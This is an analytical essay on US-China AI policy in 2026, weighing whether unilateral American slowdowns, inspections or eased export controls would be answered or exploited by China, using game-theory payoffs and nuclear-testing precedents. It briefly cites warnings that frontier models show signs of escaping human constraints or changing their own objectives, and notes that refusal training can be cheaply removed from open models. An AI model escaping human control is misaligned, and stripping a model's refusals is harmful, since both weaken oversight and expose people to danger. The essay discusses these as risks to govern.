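China's first response came before Amodei's September essay, while American officials were preparing for talks with Beijing. Around the beginning of September, the state broadcaster CCTV published a post that many observers took as the Chinese government's conditions. The first was that the two countries distinguish genuine security threats from ordinary technological competition. The second was that Washington prove that any rules applied equally to American companies, by investigating companies such as Anthropic and subjecting them to outside audits before asking China to restrict its models. China also raised the possibility of joint testing, and perhaps regulation, of capabilities that could cause serious harm.

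The Center for American Progress argued that the United States had already mostly met the second condition. Washington had restricted Anthropic's and OpenAI's releases, state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI, and an Illinois law would require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. The argument is only partly convincing, because an audit due in 2028 offers little reassurance in 2026. The secrecy of the American framework also made it hard for Chinese officials to see what rules American companies were following.

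After Amodei's essay, Chinese commentators treated the call for a slowdown as part of the contest with China. In the state-run Global Times, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quoted experts who thought that Amodei and the officials opposing him both wanted to contain China and keep the American lead. Ma Jihua, a telecoms specialist, said, "No company will actually slow down," and expected each to keep going while urging the others to stop.

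On this reading, American actions counted as hostile whether they showed restraint or not, which is close to what Osgood meant by psycho-logic. But Amodei had given the experts some grounds for suspicion. Alongside his plan to slow down, he urged Washington to tighten controls on chip exports to China and to crack down on Chinese companies that allegedly trained their models on the output of American ones. Gorbachev caused a similar problem in 1985 when he combined his test moratorium with demands about American missile defences.

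The Foreign Ministry was less specific. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said on 14 September that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper sound global governance of AI, and that all parties should promote the open development of AI. He offered no Chinese restraint in return.

Other Chinese statements showed more concern about losing control of AI. At the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China promotes, Xi said countries should ensure that AI was "always under human control". In November the Communist Party's theoretical journal, Qiushi, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. It said an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence*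 (November 2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay is evidence that some people in the party take the danger seriously, but it did not commit Chinese laboratories to anything.

Two days after Amodei and Altman published their November essays, senior Chinese specialists rejected a slowdown at a forum in Hong Kong, according to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on the South China Morning Post. Gao Wen, who directs a large state laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said: "Development is paramount." Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, thought evidence and markets should set the pace, not a handful of company chiefs. He suggested treating AI like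 civil aviation, which has strict safety rules but still encourages new technology.

The specialists acknowledged some danger. Gao would restrict systems that could exceed their original design or change their own objectives, a concern close to some of Amodei's. Xue Lan, the Tsinghua University professor who chaired the panel, warned that leading companies might not know in advance when a model would break the limits they had set. These men advise the government but do not speak for it, so their remarks are an early indication of the Chinese response rather than an official refusal.

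### What the two governments agreed

Trump and Xi reached some agreements on AI in the same months. After they met in Washington on 25 September, the White House announced a communication channel for AI incidents. Like the 1963 hotline, it does not limit what either side can build. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two countries would also hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November.

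Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi stressed human control, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). Within about a week of the summit, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, The Star reported (*Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day of their joint declaration with Putin on nuclear risks. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to set minimum guardrails for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it specifically. Bessent said the next day that they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If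 both governments mean this, it extends the Lima statement from nuclear weapons to all military uses. The effect would depend largely on what "involved" means, since it could include a person who approves a computer's list of targets in a few seconds.

Just before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute over chips remained unresolved after the meeting. It is unclear whether officials held the separate dialogue planned for November. The two summits produced some broad principles and a way to report accidents, but no known limit on training or releasing a model.

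### Which steps had an answer

The table lists the main steps and the responses to them by early December 2026. It leaves out the summit agreements because the two governments negotiated them together.

| Step | Who took it | Kind of step | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons, 2022 | American, British and French governments | Declaration | China agreed to a narrower statement with the United States in 2024 |
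| Limits on new models, June 2026 | American government | Act, with secret terms | No known Chinese limit; Washington had not invited one |
| Training halts, July 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Acts after accidents | None to expect; each company was dealing with its own incident |
| Letter on pacing, summer 2026 | Employees of AI companies | Appeal | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |
| Access for outside evaluators, September 2026 | Anthropic | Act | A voluntary American accord recommended similar steps |
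| Training delay and 14-day wait, November 2026 | Anthropic | Acts | OpenAI disclosed a slowdown of its own; no known matching wait |

China has responded only to the declaration on nuclear weapons, and neither its government nor any of its laboratories is known to have slowed down in response to American restraint. Within the United States, the six companies that signed the accord partly matched Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators, though they may have been responding to White House pressure or to the July incidents as much as to Anthropic.

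It is too early to judge the measures of 30 November. Gorbachev answered Bush within eight days in 1991, but NATO took nearly six months to respond to the Soviet troop cuts of 1988. The November measures may also be too small to prompt a response. A Chinese laboratory can learn very little about American intentions from a two-week wait inside one company, particularly if it cannot check that the wait takes place. A competitor in California may learn more, because engineers change jobs and news spreads between companies.

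### Amodei's statement of 6 December

Less than a week after announcing his company's slowdown, Amodei opposed a unilateral pause by the whole American industry. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reports that he wanted a pause only if it was global and included China. He called the chances of China joining "very low" but said "we should try". If China did join, researchers might gain at least an extra year or two to work on safety. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, adds that the pause would have to be verifiable.

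This is consistent with what Anthropic said in June about a pause by one laboratory, and with taking small steps alone. A company that delays one model by six weeks risks much less than a country that stops for a year. But Amodei did not expect small American steps to lead China to match them. He thought a global slowdown was more likely than a pause, and expected it to come from separate limits on each side. Democracies would introduce controls, including security and export measures that held China back, while the Chinese Communist Party would limit its own AI for fear of losing power. The experts in the Global Times had accused him in September of wanting to slow China down, and he was now describing export controls as part of how that would happen.

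## Whether one power's AI restraint would be answered or exploited

Amodei slowed his company down and, within a week, opposed a unilateral pause by the United States. Some other writers think any American slowdown would give China the lead, while others think a modest one would be worthwhile even if China ignored it.

### The fear of a lost lead

People who expect exploitation usually think a lost lead would be hard or impossible to regain. Thiessen (2026), in the Washington Post column *The AI danger that matters most?*, contrasted AI with the missile race, in which the United States could have closed a Soviet lead in intercontinental missiles by building faster. Thiessen quoted Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, who thinks catching up may not be possible with AI because each generation helps to build the next, so a country that falls behind has poorer tools for catching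 up and the gap keeps growing.

Even a temporary gap might be dangerous. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei suggested that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. On this view, the 0 in the earlier payoff table, for a side that holds back while its rival races, could mean defeat.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks how a marginal advantage in one model would become military domination, and why factories, energy and alliances would count for so little. His objection is strongest against warnings about short delays, because even if a three-year delay would be decisive, a three-week delay might not be.

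Many safety measures would also slow a country's AI development much less than a pause would. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 per cent, compared with a tenfold American advantage in computing power. That estimate excludes a full halt, but most people who support a halt want both countries to stop together.

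### Leverage first, or a verified agreement

Another group would limit AI only from a position of strength. Testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China catch up. Anthropic argued similarly in a 2026 paper on AI leadership that the main task for the United States and its allies was to avoid squandering their advantage. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) found that export controls had substantially slowed China without stopping it from producing competitive models.

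In his June essay, Amodei explained how this advantage might eventually bring China in. Democracies would share chips within a coalition and deny them to outsiders, then gradually admit other countries that met the coalition's standards. A rival would thus have a reason to accept limits.

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They therefore think the United States should be prepared to threaten to throttle trade to get a deal that limits both sides.

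Leverage works only if the rival knows what it would get by giving way. In his November essay, Amodei wanted coordination with China on safety while the United States kept its export controls. That may protect the American lead, but it leaves Beijing without knowing which controls the United States would lift if China slowed down. Chinese officials may also suspect that a deal would weaken China permanently. A columnist in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* recalled telling a counterpart in Beijing how long the United States and the Soviet Union had taken to build nuclear coordination, to which the counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

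Supporters of a verified agreement want each side to have evidence of the other's restraint before taking a serious risk itself. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues for shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that would not depend on trust. The campaign group Pause AI also wants an international halt under a treaty that China signs.

Goldstein and Salib (2025) argued in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that the United States and China have more reason to agree on a truce the closer they are in the AI race. They imagined a ten-mile race in which the winner receives 50 million dollars and the loser is shot. A runner who is nine and a half miles ahead may as well run, but two runners at the starting line would do better to call the race off, because either could lose. They suggested a joint frontier AI laboratory, so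 that both countries would get the most powerful AI at the same time.

Their argument is less persuasive to a government that believes it has a comfortable lead. A verified agreement might also take years. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommended in 2026 that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to start preparing verification measures, so that they would be available later. In the meantime, inspectors could practise by verifying small unilateral steps.

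### How a shared danger changes the payoffs

In the earlier table, an exploiter wins 5 by racing while its rival holds back, and 4 if both hold back. Suppose that racing alone also carries a probability *r* of a disaster that ruins both countries and is worth 0 to each. Racing alone is then worth:

5 × (1 − *r*)

At a risk of 10 per cent, the expected payoff from exploitation is 4.5, so exploitation is still the better choice. At 20 per cent it is 4, the same as mutual restraint, and at 30 per cent it is 3.5. Once *r* exceeds 0.2, even a purely selfish power would rather match its rival's restraint than exploit it, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game.

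Such a power may still race. If it expects its rival to race, racing too is worth more than the 0 it gets by falling behind, unless disaster is certain. Its choice also depends on its own estimate of the risk. Suppose American officials put *r* at 30 per cent and Chinese officials put it at 10 per cent. China would then expect 4.5 from racing alone and would take advantage of an American halt. American officials might attribute this to malice, when the cause was a disagreement about the technology's risk.

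Evidence about the danger may therefore do as much to persuade China to reciprocate as evidence about American intentions. A leading Chinese party journal has warned about losing control of AI, but senior specialists there have rejected a slowdown. American warnings may not persuade these specialists, since many Chinese experts suspect that the warnings are meant to keep China behind. An experiment that a Chinese laboratory can repeat would be more convincing.

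Some writers think restraint can be worthwhile even if nobody answers it. This is possible only if falling behind is worth more than 0. Suppose a country gets 2 from racing and 1 from falling behind if disaster is avoided, and 0 if it isn't. If a race between both sides has a 60 per cent chance of disaster, racing is worth 2 × 0.4, or 0.8. Holding back alone is worth more only if it reduces the risk below 20 per cent, which is a lot to expect from one country. But if a short delay lowers the country's payoff only from 2 to 1.8, reducing the risk from 60 to 55 per cent is enough. Unanswered restraint is easiest to defend when it is brief and when the country that slows down is the one closest to the danger.

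The most detailed case of this kind is *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, by Parrack (2026) of the research group Forethought. Parrack defines pacing as running AI research below maximum speed while continuing to use AI. He or she argues that a steadier pace might not slow the United States at all, because accidents, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months. Pacing would also give American laboratories time to protect their models from spies. However, Parrack assumes that pacing has safety benefits and asks only whether it would put the United States at too great a disadvantage.

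The benefits of slowing down depend on how researchers use the time. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to reveal much about the dangers of stronger ones. He thought another year or two now, spent on making AI behave as intended, could greatly reduce the risk. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström doubts that slowing down is enough. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he compares AI developers to people driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who need to stop the car. His argument supports a longer halt, but that would also give a rival more time to move ahead.

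### Reassuring a rival that fears defeat

A country might also gain from restraint that its rival doesn't reciprocate, if that restraint makes the rival less likely to start a war. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider a government that expects AI to leave it at the mercy of the United States and so might attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war. They doubt that AI will necessarily give anyone such a decisive advantage, but a rival could still attack out of fear that it will.

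Patell and Guest use "restraint" to mean a decision by the United States not to threaten other countries' survival, even if it acquires AI that would let it do so easily. They do not propose slower development. Those countries would be hard to convince, because a president may be sincere today and change his mind once he has overwhelming power, or his successor may want something different. Penalties that would deter the United States now might also look trivial once AI had made it far richer and stronger.

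Besides Fearon's sunk costs and tied hands, they consider *installment costs*, which a government incurs over time whatever it does, and *reducible costs*, which it incurs at the start but partly recovers by keeping its promise.

An example shows why sunk costs fail to signal restraint in the model. Suppose the United States would lose 20 in a preventive war, and an aggressive American government could gain 100 by using its AI to dominate others. A restrained government would accept a sunk cost of up to 20 to send a signal that prevented the war. An aggressive one would accept up to 120, because the signal would spare it the war and leave it free to dominate afterwards. The aggressive government would therefore copy any signal that the restrained one was willing to send. A penalty for breaking a promise of restraint could deter the aggressive government, but only if the penalty were at least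 100.

Such a penalty is hard to find. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign enemy, and a country with overwhelming power would have less reason to care about its reputation abroad. Patell and Guest therefore consider placing valuable assets under another country's control. For example, the United States could house many of its AI chips abroad and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if Washington broke its promise. But an aggressive United States might take the chips back by force, and Patell and Guest think Washington is very unlikely to agree to this today.

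They also suggest measures that the United States could begin sooner. It could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how AI models should behave, or require the president to consult Congress before a first strike. No single measure would be enough, but several together might be. A rival will be unsure whether AI can give the United States a decisive advantage and whether Americans would abuse it, so the measures only need to reassure the rival enough that it doesn't start a war.

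If everyone knew that the winner would take all, an exploiter would fake any number of small concessions while it waited, but faking them is less attractive when the prize is doubtful and distant. Patell and Guest also cite a finding, from research on Google DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, that Chinese military researchers saw private American companies' abilities as an extension of American power. If Chinese officials still think this way, they may treat a step by Anthropic or OpenAI as partly an American step, even though Washington had no part in it.

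A government's promise about how it will use AI does nothing to prevent an accident during development, but it could make a slowdown easier. China would have less reason to race if it felt safer about coming second.

### How long a pause the American lead could absorb

Osgood wanted a first step that would not seriously harm a country if its rival failed to reciprocate. Recent estimates of the American lead in AI models give a rough idea of how large that step could be. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that China's best models were several months or more behind. Dan Wang's November 2026 article *America and China*, in Freedom Frequency, puts the gap at six to nine months, and Parrack puts it at a few months.

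The table assumes that every American laboratory stops completely while China continues at its present speed.

| Length of the pause | If the lead is three months | If the lead is six months | If the lead is nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | Loses 15% of the lead | Loses 8% | Loses 5% |
| Three months | Loses all of it | Loses half | Loses a third |
| One year | Ends nine months behind | Ends six months behind | Ends three months behind |

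A two-week pause is small in Osgood's sense on any of these estimates. A three-month pause is a serious risk, and the United States would struggle to judge that risk in advance because the pause could erase anywhere from a third of its lead to all of it. A year-long pause is far longer than GRIT allows as a first move, though the two countries might work up to one through a series of matched steps.

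Anthropic's 14-day wait is a smaller concession than the table suggests, because it applies to one company and stops only one use of a new model. But the company repeats it with each model that advances the frontier. Häggström supposes, optimistically in his view, that AI will need six more generations after self-improvement takes off. Six waits would then total 84 days. Häggström still considers that too little, but it shows how a government could build a larger concession out of small ones and stop after any of them.

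Parrack thinks the lead in models is the wrong thing to protect. The United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China; Wang estimates roughly seven times. Suppose China has one unit of computing power and the United States has nine. If China spent half a unit on research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 8.5 units left for running AI and China would have half a unit. The United States would therefore have 17 times as much for the economy and, if necessary, for defence.

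Computing power could also help the United States recover time lost to a pause. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory with 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese one might do research about 1.9 times as fast, if their models were equally good. At that speed, it would need a little over three months to make up for a three-month pause and about 13 months to make up for a year-long one.

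If American laboratories were already moving at nearly twice the speed of Chinese ones, their lead should grow by most of a year every year. Yet Chan and Wang, writing seven months apart, both measured the lead in months, which is a reason to doubt that American laboratories are already so much faster. The speed advantage may come mostly in the future, as AI does more of the research, or Chinese laboratories may be making up the difference by copying. Parrack also considers whether China might pool its computing power while American companies could not, and whether export controls might fail. Either would increase the disadvantages of a pause.

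### Where the comparison with nuclear testing fails

#### A pause is hard to see

Other countries can detect most nuclear tests from a distance, but a laboratory that stops training a model leaves no comparable sign. Outsiders may see that a data centre is using electricity, but its chips could be training a new model or running existing ones for customers.

Patell and Guest point out that a rival would have to check both that the AI systems it can examine are what their owners say they are and that there are no others in a secret data centre. The second check requires a search of the whole country's computing power. Goldstein and Salib are more hopeful, because the most powerful systems will probably need large and conspicuous facilities, and the two sides would not need to inspect every small model. That helps with a cap on the largest training runs, but much less with a promise about how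 researchers use an existing model, since such use needs no new building.

A unilateral step has one advantage over a treaty, which requires each side to make sure that the other is complying everywhere. A government that wants to prove its own restraint can choose something it is able to show, such as a single idle training site, and invite the rival to inspect it. The rival can then confirm that the site is idle, though not what is happening elsewhere.

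#### Progress compounds

Analysts at Fudan University report Anthropic's estimate that the length of task AI models can reliably handle doubles about every four months. At that rate, two weeks of progress adds about 8 per cent, three months adds 68 per cent, and a year multiplies the length by eight. If both countries keep doubling at the same rate, a country that starts two weeks late stays two weeks behind, so a pause is less alarming than it sounds from these figures.

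Brose's warning holds only if the leader is also improving faster. Suppose two countries start level, and one doubles its models' abilities every three months while the other takes four. After a year the slower country is four months behind, and after two years it is eight. This might happen if the leader's better models sped up the leader's research. A two-week lead seems too short to change either country's rate much, but a one-year lead might.

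Goldstein and Salib reach a similar conclusion about the value of a lead. They suppose that a 5 per cent AI advantage might bring an extra 5 per cent of the world's income, and a 10 per cent advantage an extra 20 per cent. In such a race, small changes in the lead matter least when the two sides are nearly level. Compounding is therefore a strong reason to avoid a long unanswered pause but only a weak reason to avoid a short one.

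#### Companies race inside each country

When Kennedy gave up atmospheric tests, no other American could carry one out, but a company that slows its AI research can lose customers and staff to another American company long before China reacts. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a September 2026 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin thought the companies' competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. China also has several laboratories, so a pause by one would not show that the country had slowed down.

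Amodei thinks competition can also spread good behaviour. He asks new employees who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates mention it. This is his account of his own company, and the practices he describes may set competitors back less than a delay would. The mechanism has no obvious equivalent between governments, which do not compete for recruits in this way.

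If only one company slows down, a foreign government cannot tell whether the country has made a concession or just changed which company leads. A law that covered every laboratory in the country would solve more of the problem.

#### Models and methods spread

A country's nuclear test ban did not depend much on whether its rival could copy its bombs, but in AI, Parrack argues, China could close much of its gap with the United States overnight by stealing American models, copying research secrets or training its own models on the output of American ones. OpenAI has claimed that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese laboratory, trained on the output of OpenAI's models, though Goldstein and Salib note that OpenAI had not published evidence.

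If Chinese laboratories depend partly on copying American advances, slower American progress will slow them too, so they would gain less from exploiting an American pause than the table suggests. But this protection disappears as they catch up, because they would have to make more of the discoveries themselves and might learn to do so.

Releasing models openly also makes some forms of restraint hard to undo or enforce, because a laboratory cannot recall a model once others have downloaded it. Patell and Guest add that anyone with a copy can cheaply remove the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. A Chinese promise to slow future models would leave the existing ones in circulation.

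#### A country that falls behind may not be safe

GRIT depends on a secure nuclear deterrent, but no equivalent stock of AI protects a country from a rival with much better AI.

But the United States and China still have nuclear weapons. To make either country helpless, AI would have to reduce the harm from nuclear retaliation to a level the attacker could accept. Patell and Guest cite work suggesting that this would require demanding technical conditions. Until AI can do that, a country that is a few months behind is still very dangerous to attack. Nuclear weapons do not protect it from economic losses, cyberattacks or political interference, so deterrence answers only the most serious form of the objection.

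For a pause of a few weeks, the replies largely answer the worries about compounding and helplessness, and copying may even reduce what a rival gains. The replies are much weaker on secrecy and competition between companies.

### Which step to take first

A good first step should require little sacrifice, be easy for the rival to see and be possible to stop. The table compares five steps the United States might take and gives the Chinese step that would count as matching each one.

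| Step | Cost to the United States | What China could see | Can the United States undo it? | A match from China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish safety research | Very low | All that the researchers publish | No, but there is little reason to | Similar results that Americans can repeat, including failures |
| Open a site to inspection | Low to moderate, if inspectors cannot reach trade secrets | One site, and nothing elsewhere | Access can end; what inspectors have learned remains | Equal access to a major Chinese laboratory or data centre |
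| Delay the use of new AI in AI research | Low for two weeks; higher as AI does more research | Almost nothing without people inside | Yes, but not the lost time | The same wait at the leading Chinese laboratories |
| Cap training runs | Depends on the level | Large sites, but not easily what they are doing | Yes, but not the lost time | A cap that Chinese laboratories would also feel |
| Ease export controls | Potentially high | Licences and shipments | Sales can stop; sold chips remain | Fewer restrictions on rare earths, or a limit on Chinese AI |

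Publishing safety research is the easiest step, and because it is easy, it is weak evidence of American intentions. Its value is that China might learn more about the danger. In the example with *r*, a Chinese government that came to believe the risk was 30 per cent would no longer want to exploit an American halt. Researchers would have to leave out findings that mainly help others build more powerful models.

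China would learn more from inspections of a site. Anthropic has already given outside evaluators regular access, and Amodei named METR, an American research organisation, as an example of a group that might do such work. Chinese officials may not accept an American organisation's word. They would have more reason to believe a team that included Chinese scientists or experts from a third country. The Soviet government allowed something similar in 1986, when it let American scientists set up instruments near its main nuclear test site. The inspectors would still have to confirm a few facts, such as whether a set of chips was training a model, without learning the methods that American companies want to keep secret.

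Delaying the use of new AI models in research would be a clearer signal to China if evaluators could confirm that a laboratory had kept each new model from its researchers for 14 days. The US government could announce in advance that it would extend the delay to 30 days if leading Chinese laboratories adopted the same rule and let evaluators check their compliance. If they did not, the United States would lose no more than 14 days per model.

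A cap on training runs has more effect on the race, but the two governments would have trouble agreeing on what counts as equal. Suppose the United States has nine units of computing power for every Chinese one. If each used no more than one unit for training, the United States would give up most of its capacity and China none. If each cut its use by half, the nine-to-one ratio would remain, and China would still be in second place, a position Salib and Goldstein expect it to refuse. Parrack suggests that the United States could limit its research to twice China's computing power and still extend its lead. That might be a sensible American policy, but China would hardly see it as a concession. A modest limit on the size of the largest run would be simpler to start with. It would affect both countries' most advanced models, which inspectors have the best chance of finding.

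Of the five steps, easing export controls would be the easiest for China to see, and Chinese companies would probably value it. But it is also the only one that would add directly to China's power. According to TBPN Digest's *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US-China tech freeze* (2025), in October 2025 the United States suspended a rule that extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies, and China paused its restrictions on rare earths. The two governments agreed on this at a summit, so it shows that they can trade restraint in different fields, but not that either would respond to a unilateral step.

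Two months later, The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) complained that the United States was getting little in return for allowing sales of AI chips that China did not even want. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, however, mentions reports that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million of Nvidia's H200 chips. It proposes tying the quality of exported chips to that of China's own, so that the United States keeps a fixed advantage in computing power rather than the largest possible one.

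A sale of two million chips would be a poor first step under Osgood's rules, because the United States could not take them back if China gave nothing in return. A promise to add no new chip controls for six months would be much safer. Existing restrictions would stay in place, China could check the promise by reading American regulations, and the United States could end it if Chinese laboratories used the time to advance quickly. China could respond by promising no new limits on rare earths, or by opening one of its laboratories to inspection.
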